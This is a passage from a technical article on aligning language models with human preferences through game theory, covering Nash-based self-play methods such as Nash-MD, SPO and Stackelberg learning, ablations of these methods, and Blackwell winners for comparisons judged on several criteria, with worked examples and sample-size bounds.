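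We can solve this equation numerically for the running example. The last column shows how often the solution wins against the single option that does best against it.

| Reference (A, B, C) | τ | A | B | C | Worst-case chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 0 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| **Equal thirds** | 0.01 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 49.7% |
| **Equal thirds** | 0.1 | 24% | 48% | 28% | 46.9% |
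| **Equal thirds** | 1 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 46.3% |
| **80%, 10%, 10%** | 0.01 | 32% | 47% | 21% | 49.0% |
| **80%, 10%, 10%** | 0.1 | 45% | 19% | 37% | 40.3% |

A penalty of 0.01 barely changes the lottery, whichever reference we use. At 0.1 the reference matters a lot. If it strongly favours A, the solution puts too much probability on A, and an opponent who always picks C wins almost 60% of the time. The solution is still an equilibrium of the penalised game, because that opponent would incur a penalty of 0.23 for moving so far from the reference. But users who compare two answers don't apply that penalty.

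### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a version of mirror descent, a method that here adjusts probabilities by multiplying them. Each round has two steps:

1. Pull the current policy π(t) slightly towards the reference. The mixed policy m gives each response a probability proportional to π(t)(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Multiply the probability m(y) of each response by e^(ηP(y,m)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

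Suppose we start the running example from equal weights, with a uniform reference policy and η = 1. Against the mixed policy, A wins 43.3% of the time and B and C each win 53.3%. After one round, A's weight falls to 31.1%, and the weights of B and C each rise to 34.4%.

Nash-MD measures the win rates against the mixed policy, rather than against the current policy as in ordinary mirror descent. This change lets Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitably shrinking step size, the KL distance between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds when τ is 0.1 and 8 million when τ is 0.01. Weakening the penalty by lowering τ moves the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner but greatly increases the number of rounds needed for the guarantee. The proof also assumes that each round updates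 the probability of every response exactly, which is impossible for a language model.

In practice, training draws a response y from the current model and a response y′ from an opponent, and the preference model compares them. Training then makes y more or less likely in proportion to

P(y,y′) − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)).

The opponent is a mixture of the current model and the reference. In their 2023 experiments on summarising text, Munos and colleagues varied the mixture and used Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. An opponent that was mostly the current model worked best, producing a model that beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60% of the time. Against the same RLHF model, pure self-play won 49% of the time and a model trained solely against the reference won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison with RLHF, because the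 methods used different learned models of preference.

### One model playing itself

Two competing networks take up twice the memory of one, and training them against each other is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one network is enough. If two identical copies play each other, they face the same problem because the game is symmetric, so they make the same update and stay identical. We can therefore drop one copy and let the other play itself.

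Their method, self-play preference optimisation or SPO, works like this:

1. Draw several responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Have the preference model compare every pair.
3. Reward each response with its average chance of beating the others.
4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to make responses with high rewards more likely.

If the model draws A, B, B and C in the running example, each B gets a reward of 0.53, and A and C each get 0.47. If it draws A, A, B and C instead, C's reward rises to 0.63, because C is now compared with A twice. A reward model would give C the same score both times.

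Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not on language models. When they combined the preferences of different groups so that they formed a cycle, SPO consistently found the von Neumann winner, while a method based on a reward model always settled on a single option.

### The average policy and the last one

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training. After T rounds, no opponent beats this average by an expected margin of more than 2R/T, where R is the learner's regret. The last policy can be much worse, because it can keep cycling as the weights do under sparring.

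A developer could use the average by saving copies of the model throughout training and picking one at random for each response, but Munos and colleagues point out that this would take a lot of memory. Averaging the networks' parameters would take less, but it doesn't generally give the average of their response probabilities. Theorists have therefore looked for methods whose last policy converges. Nash-MD is one, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers another. Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and use it to make the actual update from the starting point.

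*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy also converges under mirror descent with a carefully chosen step size. Normally each new policy has to stay close to the previous one. But if preferences are close enough to additive, meaning that each response contributes its own separate amount, the error still shrinks geometrically without this restriction.

The running example shows why a condition like this is necessary. Suppose that in each round we put the current policy into the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation and use the result as the next policy. With an equal reference and τ = 1, the error becomes almost nine times smaller each round once the policy is near the equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, the weaker penalty makes the equilibrium a better target, but these large steps send the policy spiraling away from it even if it starts very close.

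### Regression and direct optimisation

Reinforcement learning on long texts is noisy and hard to tune, so several methods turn the mirror-descent update into a simpler fitting problem. If the update is exact, then

ln(π(t+1)(y)/π(t)(y)) = η P(y,π(t)) − ln Z.

The left side measures how much more likely the response should become. Another method called self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) replaces ln Z by η/2 and fits the new model to the resulting numbers by least squares. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how the model generates several responses to each prompt and a judge estimates how often each would beat the others. With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of the time should become e^0.2 times as likely, an increase of 22%. A response that wins half the time should stay as likely as before.

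Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another also cancels ln Z. *REBEL* (2024) does this by fitting differences in reward, and in self-play it uses win rates as the rewards. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) also fits pairs, and according to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), it doesn't need to estimate a win rate for each response. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) groups SPPO and INPO together because both minimise a squared error. They approximate the same kind of update, so they differ mainly in how they use the comparisons.

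A multiplayer version, MNPO, trains the model against several opponents, which can be its earlier versions or different models. Varied opponents might expose weaknesses that self-play doesn't reveal. But von Neumann's theorem covers two-player games, so guarantees for more players need a separate argument.

All of these methods depend heavily on the judge. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that self-play can make a model worse when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, because the model then learns from noise. It proposes weakening the judge's preference when two answers are very similar, and training the model to keep its internal representations of them apart. The resulting model won 52.2% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. Its win rate was 47.5% after the benchmark's correction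 for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A game can only resolve cycles that the preference model represents. A model that reads both responses together can do this, but comparing 20 responses in every pairing takes 190 separate calculations. Huang and colleagues read each response once and give it a score r and a list of numbers v. Their preference model, called HRC, then computes

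s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + v(a)ᵀWv(b),

and converts s into a probability with the same formula as Bradley-Terry. The scores represent the ranking part of the preferences, and the last term, in which W is a skew-symmetric table, represents the cyclic part.

An earlier model used only the last term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length of v, there are some cycles for which this model cannot represent an additional response that beats every member. This is a serious flaw because such a response would be the Condorcet winner. HRC can represent it by giving it a high enough value of the separate score r.

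HRC's measured advantage in judging responses is small. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model recognises good answers, it improved accuracy by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. It did especially well on questions with several equally good answers, which involve ties more than cycles.

Huang and colleagues then used HRC to train language models with a method that focuses on the ranking first and gradually adds the cyclic part. Their best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%, higher than SPPO achieved with either of the older kinds of preference model. The training schedule differed as well as the preference model, so the comparison doesn't show how much representing cycles helped.

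### Letting one player respond to the other

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) drops the rule that players can't see each other's responses. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write a better one. The Leader learns to write responses that are hard to improve on. The method is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

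Without a penalty, the Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower always sees which option the Leader drew. In the running example, the Leader always picks B, the safest fixed choice. The Follower answers B with A, A with C, and C with B.

This could be useful when a person can ask for another answer. Suppose three groups of equal size each hold one of the rankings in Condorcet's example, and a user wants their favourite option. Three independent draws from the von Neumann winner include that favourite about 70% of the time. A Leader's response followed by two Follower responses covers all three options in the cycle, so it always includes the favourite.

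Pásztor and colleagues compared their method with Nash-MD and RLOO, an RLHF algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using a preference model fitted to 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, and used the same preference model to judge the results. The Leader and Nash-MD were nearly tied, with the Leader winning 50.3% of the time. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59% of the time and its own Leader 60.5% of the time, but it had the advantage of reading a first draft. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the new answers won only 49% of the time, so training for revision seems to matter.

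They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. The table compares it with a model that others trained from the same starting point by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits a model to pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check.

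| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| **DPO** | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| **Leader** | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| **Follower** | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The Follower's answers won more comparisons than the starting model's but followed checkable instructions less well. The DPO model scored slightly below the Leader on AlpacaEval, but it learned from different responses and different judges, so the gap is little evidence about the value of the game. Pásztor and colleagues also note that their method's guarantee applies only to the average policy.

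### Does the game cause the gains?

These methods usually also train on fresh responses from the current model, often use a strong judge, and sometimes learn from a stronger model's answers. Any of these changes could improve a model even if preferences had no cycles.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method whose theoretical version converges on average to a von Neumann winner. In the practical version, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them along with GPT-4o's own answer. The model then trains by DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, and the process repeats with new prompts. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

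This version has very little in common with the game. GPT-4o gives each response a single score from 0 to 6, so its ratings for a prompt can't contain a cycle, and these gains didn't come from resolving cycles. The developer also keeps one final model instead of the average that the theorem requires.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure in separate runs with Llama:

| Version | Win rate, corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate |
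|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| **Full procedure** | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| **Without GPT-4o's own answers** | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| **GPT-4o's answer always counts as better** | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| **DPO on an existing dataset** | 37.0% | 37.6% |

On the length-corrected figures, GPT-4o's answers account for more than half of the improvement, and fresh samples without them do no better than an existing dataset. On the uncorrected figures, removing GPT-4o's answers makes almost no difference, and fresh samples beat the existing dataset by about three points. The conclusion depends on the length correction, which nobody has validated for responses this long. Each version also had only one run, and the DPO run used a different amount of training.

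Other research has found more benefit from fresh samples. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and others, which found that the coverage or quality of the data alone couldn't explain the advantage of training on current responses. They also cite a 2025 study by Lanchantin and others, in which updating the source of the responses only every few steps worked about as well as updating it continuously, and much better than using a fixed dataset. However, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* points out that a model that learns only from what it already tends to write may never discover rare, excellent responses.

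The size of the gain also depends on which model rates the replies. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 62% of its gain. GPT-4o may have given better ratings, but it was also the judge in the final test, and it may favour models that have learned to write like it. AlpacaEval itself is easy to exploit. Tsai and colleagues mention an experiment in which a specially crafted reply, identical for every instruction, scored 86.5%.

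The best evidence for the game is the small Qwen experiment, where Nash-MD beat RLOO 61% of the time. Both methods started from the same model and trained on fresh responses, so fresh samples can't explain the difference. But the preference model that Nash-MD trained on also judged the responses, so the result shows that Nash-MD met its training objective more than it shows that people would get better answers. A more convincing test would use the same judge and the same supply of fresh responses for both methods, and change only whether the reward is a win rate or a fixed score. It would also report results separately for prompts with and without a Condorcet winner, because if the game helps by resolving cycles, its advantage should be largest where no Condorcet winner exists.

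It is unclear whether any widely used model is trained towards a von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues refer to "deployed NLHF" but don't name a model, and the models trained by Pásztor and colleagues and by Tsai and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters. Even a published training recipe might not settle the question, because DNO in practice amounts to repeated DPO on fresh pairs, which a developer can use without intending to solve a game.

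## What changes when options are judged on several criteria?

The von Neumann winner's guarantee relies on the linearity assumption, that a lottery's chance of being preferred is the average of its options' chances. Bhatia and colleagues question this assumption with an invented example about self-driving cars. One driving policy gives a comfortable ride and another gives a fast one. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, so it is the von Neumann winner. But a half-and-half mixture of the two policies wins a majority against each of them.

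Linearity rules this out. It implies that the mixture wins 45% of the time against the comfortable policy (the average of 50% and 40%) and 55% against the fast one. In general, no lottery can beat all of its own options under linearity, because it would then also have to beat itself.

Bhatia and colleagues explain that people care about both speed and comfort. The comfortable policy does badly on speed and the fast one does badly on comfort, while the mixture is acceptable on both. Asking people only which ride they prefer overall could not reveal this.

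The example makes sense only if each passenger can experience both kinds of driving in a single ride, because linearity holds automatically when each passenger gets just one of the two rides. In Bhatia and colleagues' driving simulation, the car draws a new policy every 18 time steps, so a single ride can contain both.

### Assuming linearity for each criterion separately

Bhatia and colleagues propose asking people about each criterion separately, for example which ride is faster and which is more comfortable. Each criterion then has its own preference matrix, and linearity only has to hold within each matrix. People's overall preference can depend on the criteria in any way. If it is a weighted average of them, linearity also holds overall, and the problem reduces to finding the von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues. Bhatia and colleagues also expect more accurate answers, because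 people tend to use rules of thumb when a question is complicated.

This weaker assumption, linearity within each criterion, is still only an approximation when people judge a blend. Suppose the fast policy always arrives before the comfortable one. A ride that alternates between them will arrive between the two, so on speed it should win 100% of comparisons against the comfortable policy and 0% against the fast one. Linearity predicts 75% and 25%. A ride that keeps changing style might also be less predictable than either policy alone.

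### Two policies that each win on one criterion

Ideally, we would find one lottery that is a von Neumann winner on every criterion, but such a lottery may not exist. Bhatia and colleagues give a simple example with two options and two criteria, where each option always wins on a different criterion. For instance, the options could be a comfortable policy that always wins on comfort and a fast policy that always wins on speed.

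A lottery now has a score vector against each opponent, which is the list of its winning probabilities, one for each criterion. If the lottery picks the comfortable policy with probability p and the opponent picks it with probability q, the lottery's scores are

- Comfort: 1/2 + (p − q)/2
- Speed: 1/2 − (p − q)/2

The lottery's comfort and speed scores always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The table gives the comfort score first, then the speed score.

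| Chance of picking the comfortable policy | Against the comfortable policy | Against the fast policy | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **75%** | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **50%** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **25%** | 0.125, 0.875 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **0%** | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 |

A lottery scores at least 1/2 on both criteria only if p equals q, so no fixed lottery can do this against every opponent. The half-and-half lottery comes closest, but it falls 1/4 short on comfort against the comfortable policy and 1/4 short on speed against the fast one.

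### Blackwell's question

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), the mathematician David Blackwell studied this kind of problem in game theory, using games in which each round produces a list of payoffs instead of one. As Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) explain in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, a player with one payoff can ask how much they are sure to win. That question has no clear meaning with several payoffs, because one result may be better in some respects and worse in others. Blackwell asked instead whether a player can guarantee that the list of payoffs falls inside a chosen set of acceptable lists, now called the target set.

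With several criteria, whether a player can guarantee success can depend on who chooses first. Abernethy and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and one of them wants the numbers to be equal. That player can always succeed by going second and copying the other's number, but can't guarantee success by going first.

The same thing happens with the two driving policies when the target is at least 1/2 on both criteria. A player who knows the opponent's lottery can copy it and score (1/2, 1/2), but a player who must announce a lottery first can guarantee only 1/4 on both. With a single criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem means that going first is no disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem no longer holds for the worst result over several criteria.

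The order of play matters because an opponent's mixture can do less damage than any of its parts. Suppose the player has announced an equal mix of the comfortable and fast policies. An opponent who picks the comfortable policy pushes the comfort score down to 1/4, and one who picks the fast policy does the same to the speed score. But an opponent who mixes the two equally leaves both scores at 1/2, because the loss on each criterion against one policy is cancelled by a gain against the other. With a single criterion, the damage from a mixture is always the average of the damage from its parts, so it can't be less than the damage from every part. With several criteria, an opponent who goes second can target whichever one is weak, while an opponent who goes first gives the player a chance to copy their choice.

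### Succeeding on average

Blackwell found that the disadvantage of going first disappears if the game is repeated and only the average matters. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, Katz asks whether a player can force the average payoff towards a set fixed beforehand. If so, the set is called approachable. The player still chooses without knowing the opponent's next move, but can use what happened in earlier rounds.

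Blackwell's theorem applies to target sets that are convex (they contain every average of their members) and closed (they include their own boundary). Such a set is approachable exactly when, for every lottery the opponent could announce, the player has a reply whose expected scores fall in the set. In pairwise comparisons, the player can always copy the opponent's lottery, which gives an expected score of 1/2 on every criterion. So every closed convex set that contains this point is approachable, however badly the criteria conflict.

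Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the strategy:

1. Calculate the average score vector so far and find the nearest point in the target set.
2. Use the direction from the average to that point to give each criterion a weight, which turns the list of scores into a single payoff.
3. Play a lottery that does as well as possible on that payoff against the worst opponent.

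The last step is an ordinary zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies. The weights change from round to round as different criteria fall short of the target, and after T rounds the distance between the average and the target is at most proportional to 1/√T.

With the two driving policies, the player picks the one that wins on whichever criterion is behind. If the average comfort score is below 1/2, the player picks the comfortable policy, which scores at least 1/2 on comfort against any opponent. If a round pushes the comfort total above an even score, it does so by at most half a point, and the player then switches to the fast policy. Neither total is ever more than half a point below even, so after 100 rounds both average winning probabilities are at least 0.495.

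No-regret learning, which the dueling bandit methods use, is a special case of approachability. We treat the regret about each option as a separate criterion, and the target is that no average regret is positive. A learner who knew the opponent's next lottery could pick the best reply and have no regret, so the target is approachable. Abernethy and colleagues proved that, conversely, any no-regret algorithm for a broad class of problems can be converted into a strategy for approaching a convex set.

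But someone who wants to use a single lottery can't adapt it to each rival. The opponent in these comparisons stands for any alternative that people might prefer, and there may be no repeated rounds to average over. Bhatia and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a game played once, and look for a lottery that comes as close as possible to the target when none can reach it.

### The definition of a Blackwell winner

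Write P_j for the preference matrix of criterion j. The score of lottery w against lottery u on that criterion is

P_j(w,u) = Σ w(a)u(b)P_j(a,b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options a and b. With k criteria, the score vector is

s(w,u) = (P₁(w,u), …, P_k(w,u)).

The target set S contains the score vectors we declare acceptable in advance. Bhatia and colleagues require that raising a score never makes an acceptable vector unacceptable. The target is achievable if some lottery keeps its score vector inside S against every opponent. If the target isn't achievable, we look for the lottery that misses it by the least. Write dist(s,S) for the distance from a score vector s to the nearest point of S. A Blackwell winner is a lottery w that minimises

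max over u of dist(s(w,u), S).

A Blackwell winner is a lottery whose score vector is as close as possible to the target when it faces its worst opponent. One exists whenever the target contains at least one score vector, because small changes in a lottery change this distance only slightly. If the target is closed and achievable, the Blackwell winners are exactly the lotteries that achieve it.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance. Suppose one lottery falls 0.3 short on a single criterion, and another falls 0.2 short on each of two. The second is closer to the target if only the largest shortfall counts, but the first is closer if we add up the shortfalls. The examples below use the largest shortfall.

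The two driving policies show how the target affects the result. The table includes two targets that Bhatia and colleagues suggest for trading off comfort and speed. One requires at least 0.4 on both, and the other requires at least 0.3 on both and a total of at least 0.9.

| Target | Chance of the comfortable policy in the Blackwell winner | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 0.5 on both** | 50% | 0.25 |
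| **At least 0.4 on both** | 50% | 0.15 |
| **At least 0.3 on both, total at least 0.9** | 50% | 0.05 |
| **At least 0.25 on both** | 50% | 0 |
| **At least 0.2 on both** | anything from 40% to 60% | 0 |
| **At least 0.4 on comfort and 0.1 on speed** | 80% | 0 |

The target of at least 0.5 on both criteria is approachable but not achievable, while at least 0.25 on both is achievable. Several lotteries achieve any lower target, so with such a target the definition would not determine which one to choose.

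Setting the target too high doesn't always change the winner. No lottery can guarantee more than 1/2 on every criterion, because an opponent can copy it. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that when the target is the same minimum on every criterion, and that minimum is 1/2 or more, the Blackwell winner is always the lottery with the highest guaranteed score on its worst criterion. A target of 0.9 on both comfort and speed still gives the half-and-half lottery, but its distance from the target is 0.65 instead of 0.25.

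The conflict between criteria is usually less extreme. Suppose the comfortable policy wins 90% of comparisons on comfort, the fast one wins 60% on speed, and the target is at least 1/2 on both. A lottery that picks the comfortable policy with probability p falls short by 0.4(1 − p) on comfort against the comfortable policy, and by 0.1p on speed against the fast one. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, so the Blackwell winner picks the comfortable policy 80% of the time and misses the target by 0.08. Each policy's share is proportional to its lead on the criterion where it wins, so small changes in opinion lead to small changes in the lottery. The von Neumann winner for two options instead gives all the weight to whichever one has a majority, however small.

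### With one criterion, we get the von Neumann winner

When there is only one criterion and the target is a winning probability of at least 1/2, the Blackwell winners are exactly the von Neumann winners. A von Neumann winner always exists, so the target is always achievable.

In the running example of A, B and C, the von Neumann winner is at distance 0 from this target. Always choosing B guarantees only 40%, so its distance is 0.1. If we lowered the target to 0.4, B alone would also be a Blackwell winner, even though 60% of people prefer A to it. So a Blackwell winner is sure to have the von Neumann winner's guarantee only if the target requires it.

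### Why not just weight the criteria?

A more familiar way to handle several criteria is to give each a weight, combine their matrices into one weighted average, and find the von Neumann winner of the result. Bhatia and colleagues prove that this is a special case of their method. If the weights are λ₁, …, λ_k and add up to 1, the corresponding target contains every score vector z with

λ₁z₁ + … + λ_k z_k ≥ 1/2.

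This target is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. It is always achievable, because a von Neumann winner of the combined matrix has a weighted score of at least 1/2 against every opponent. A lottery achieves the target exactly when it is a von Neumann winner of that matrix, however we measure distance.

The reverse isn't true, as the two driving policies show. If comfort has weight λ and speed has weight 1 − λ, the comfortable policy beats the fast one with a combined probability of λ. The von Neumann winner always picks the comfortable policy when λ is above 1/2 and the fast one when λ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the policies tie, so every lottery is a von Neumann winner. No choice of weights makes an even mix of the two policies the only von Neumann winner, though it is the only Blackwell winner for a target of at least 1/2 on both criteria.

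Weighting has this limitation because it lets a large enough gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another. With equal weights, scores of 1 on comfort and 0 on speed are as good as 1/2 on both. Setting a minimum for each criterion rules out the lopsided result, so it can favour a mixture where weighting cannot.

Weighting can also create a cycle that wasn't in the criteria. Suppose comfort ranks three policies A, B, C, speed ranks them B, C, A, and safety ranks them C, A, B, like Condorcet's three voters. Each criterion is consistent, but with equal weights the policies form a cycle, and the von Neumann winner picks each a third of the time. The Blackwell winner for a target of at least 1/2 on all three criteria is the same lottery, so weighting can sometimes find the Blackwell winner.

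### More criteria weaken the guarantee

That lottery has a low worst score, since it beats A on comfort only a sixth of the time. The result gets worse as we add criteria. Suppose there are k criteria, and on each one a different option always beats all the others. Against the best option on a given criterion, a lottery ties when it picks that same option and loses otherwise, so its score there is half the probability it gives that option. The highest score it can guarantee on every criterion is 1/(2k), which it reaches by giving the k options equal probabilities. This is 1/4 for two criteria and 1/10 for five.

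Zhang and colleagues worry that if an opponent can choose both the rival policy and the criterion, every policy could look bad, even though some are clearly better than others. They therefore penalise the opponent for moving far from a reference policy. This penalty becomes important when the options are a language model's responses.

The Blackwell winner can also leave out a sensible compromise. Suppose we add a balanced policy that is second best on both criteria. It always beats the fast policy on comfort and the comfortable policy on speed, but it always loses to the comfortable policy on comfort and to the fast policy on speed. With a target of at least 1/2 on both criteria, the Blackwell winner still picks the comfortable and fast policies half the time each. This mixture guarantees at least 1/4 on both criteria, while the balanced policy alone would score 0 on one criterion against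 each of the other two policies.

This seems wrong if the balanced policy is only slightly slower than the fast one and only slightly less comfortable than the comfortable one. The matrices record how often people notice a difference, not how much it matters to them. The result changes if people often can't tell the policies apart. Suppose the balanced policy wins 45% of the time on comfort against the comfortable policy, and 45% on speed against the fast one. It guarantees 0.45 on both criteria, so the Blackwell winner puts all its probability on it. The switch happens when these two figures pass 25%, so with three options a Blackwell winner can also change suddenly.

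### How this relates to Pareto optimality

A reviewer of Bhatia and colleagues' paper objected that the target set was ad hoc and asked for a comparison with Pareto optimality, a standard way to handle conflicting criteria. A lottery is Pareto optimal if no other lottery does at least as well on every criterion against every opponent, and better in at least one case. A lottery that fails this test seems hard to justify, since we could improve it in one case without making it worse in any other.

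But Pareto optimality often leaves too many choices. With only the comfortable and fast policies, any change to the lottery raises its scores on one criterion and lowers them on the other, so every lottery is Pareto optimal, including the two that always pick the same policy. Someone still has to decide how much comfort to give up for speed, and a target set is one way to state that decision. In this example, a target set can select any lottery, because only the lottery that picks the comfortable policy with probability p scores at least p/2 on comfort and (1 − p)/2 on speed. Weighting the criteria cannot single out a lottery between the two extremes, because equal weights make all the lotteries tie and unequal weights always select an extreme.

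A Blackwell winner isn't always Pareto optimal. Suppose one option beats another 60% of the time on both criteria, and the target is a score of at least 0.4 on both. Always picking the worse option meets this target, so it is a Blackwell winner, even though always picking the better one scores higher on both criteria against every opponent. A unique Blackwell winner, however, is always Pareto optimal. Raising a score never makes an acceptable result unacceptable, so a lottery that improves on a Blackwell winner can't be further from the target under the usual measures of distance, and must be a Blackwell winner too. When there are several, choosing the one with the highest total score over all criteria and opponents guarantees Pareto optimality.

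## How is a Blackwell winner computed, and how many comparisons does it take?

Finding a Blackwell winner means comparing infinitely many lotteries, each against infinitely many opponents. If the target set is convex, standard software can still find one quickly. Collecting enough data is harder, because people have to compare the options on every criterion.

### Why a convex target makes the search easier

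Bhatia and colleagues prove that a lottery's worst-case distance from the target is a convex function of its weights, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries in any proportion is no farther from the target than the weighted average of their distances. For example, suppose one lottery misses the target by 0.3 against its worst opponent and another misses it by 0.1. Against any opponent, an equal mix of the two has a score vector halfway between theirs. The point halfway between their nearest acceptable vectors is also acceptable, because the target is convex, and it is at most 0.2 from the mixture's score vector. The mixture therefore misses the target by at most 0.2. Because the worst-case distance is convex, a lottery is a Blackwell winner if no small change to its weights brings it closer to the target.

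To find the greatest distance between a lottery's scores and the target set, we only need to check single options as opponents. The lottery's scores against a mixture are a weighted average of its scores against the options in the mixture. Because the target set is convex, the distance from these average scores to the set is at most the weighted average of the distances for each option. At least one option in the mixture therefore puts the lottery's scores at least as far from the set as the mixture does.

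This shortcut can fail if the target isn't convex. In the earlier example, one driving policy always wins on comfort and the other on speed. Suppose we accept any result with at least 0.75 on *either* criterion. The half-and-half lottery scores 0.25 on comfort and 0.75 on speed against the comfortable policy, and the reverse against the fast one, so both results are acceptable. But against an equal mix of the two, it scores 0.5 on both criteria, which isn't acceptable.

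### A linear program for minimum scores

The simplest targets set a minimum score t_j for each criterion j. If distance means the largest shortfall, we can find a Blackwell winner with a linear program much like the one for the von Neumann winner. The unknowns are the weights and the shortfall s:

- Minimise s,
- subject to Σ w(a)P_j(a,b) ≥ t_j − s for every option b and every criterion j,
- with Σ w(a) = 1, w(a) ≥ 0 for every option a, and s ≥ 0.

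Five options and five criteria give 25 of the main inequalities. If the smallest possible s is 0, the lottery achieves the target.

In the milder conflict from before, the comfortable policy wins 90% of comparisons on comfort, and both minimums are 1/2. If the lottery picks the comfortable policy with probability p, the program's inequality for comfort against that policy is 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) ≥ 0.5 − s. This simplifies to s ≥ 0.4(1 − p), which matches the shortfall we calculated earlier.

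Bhatia and colleagues note that a linear program also works for any other convex target with flat sides, such as one that requires a total score of at least 0.9. The program then also chooses an acceptable score vector for each opponent, and no score against that opponent may fall more than s below the corresponding entry in the vector.

### Curved targets and other distances

A target can also have a curved boundary, for example if the product of two scores has to be at least 0.2. Bhatia and colleagues describe two general algorithms for such cases. Both improve the lottery in small steps and return the average of all the lotteries they tried, but they require different information about the target.

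One algorithm needs only the distance from a score vector to the target. At each step it moves the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and calculates the worst-case distance both times. The difference between the two distances gives a rough estimate of the slope, which the algorithm uses to reduce the worst-case distance. With d options, k criteria and ordinary straight-line distance, it needs about kd²/ε² distance calculations to get within ε of the best possible result, ignoring constants and logarithms.

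The other algorithm also needs the nearest acceptable score vector. At each step, it finds the lottery's worst opponent and compares the lottery's scores against that opponent with the nearest acceptable scores. It then gives more weight to options that do well against that opponent on the criteria where the lottery falls short. It gets within ε after 2k ln(d)/ε² steps. For five options, five criteria and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,600 steps, each with five distance calculations and one search for a nearest point.

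A reviewer of Bhatia and colleagues' paper objected that they say little about how to calculate these distances, and that calculating even one could take a lot of computation. This is a fair concern for complicated targets, but when the targets are minimum scores, each shortfall is just a subtraction.

### Working from estimated tables

As with one criterion, Bhatia and colleagues use the observed shares of wins as if they were the true preference matrices. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. The error is the resulting lottery's distance from the target minus a true Blackwell winner's distance, with each measured against its own worst opponent.

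Suppose every estimated entry is within e of the true one. The error is then at most 2e, for three reasons:

1. The chosen lottery's true distance is at most e more than its estimated distance. As with one criterion, its scores are off by at most e, and the distance can't change by more than the scores do.
2. Its estimated distance is no larger than that of the true Blackwell winner, because it is the best lottery for the estimated tables.
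3. The true Blackwell winner's estimated distance is at most e more than its true distance.

It remains to work out how large e is. In Bhatia and colleagues' model, each comparison is one person's answer about a random pair on a random criterion. After n comparisons, each combination of a pair and a criterion has about 2n/(d²k) answers, and the error in an observed share shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lottery's error is therefore at most

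c √((d²k/n) ln(cdk/δ)),

where c is a constant. The logarithm is there because all the entries have to be accurate at once. The bound holds for every convex target when distance means the largest shortfall, provided n is larger than about d²k times the same logarithm.

With five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, d²k/ε² is 12,500, or 250 answers for each of the 50 combinations of a pair and a criterion. This leaves out constants and logarithms, which make a big difference. By a standard inequality, being 95% sure that every entry is within 0.05 of its true value takes about 1,520 answers per combination, or 76,000 in all.

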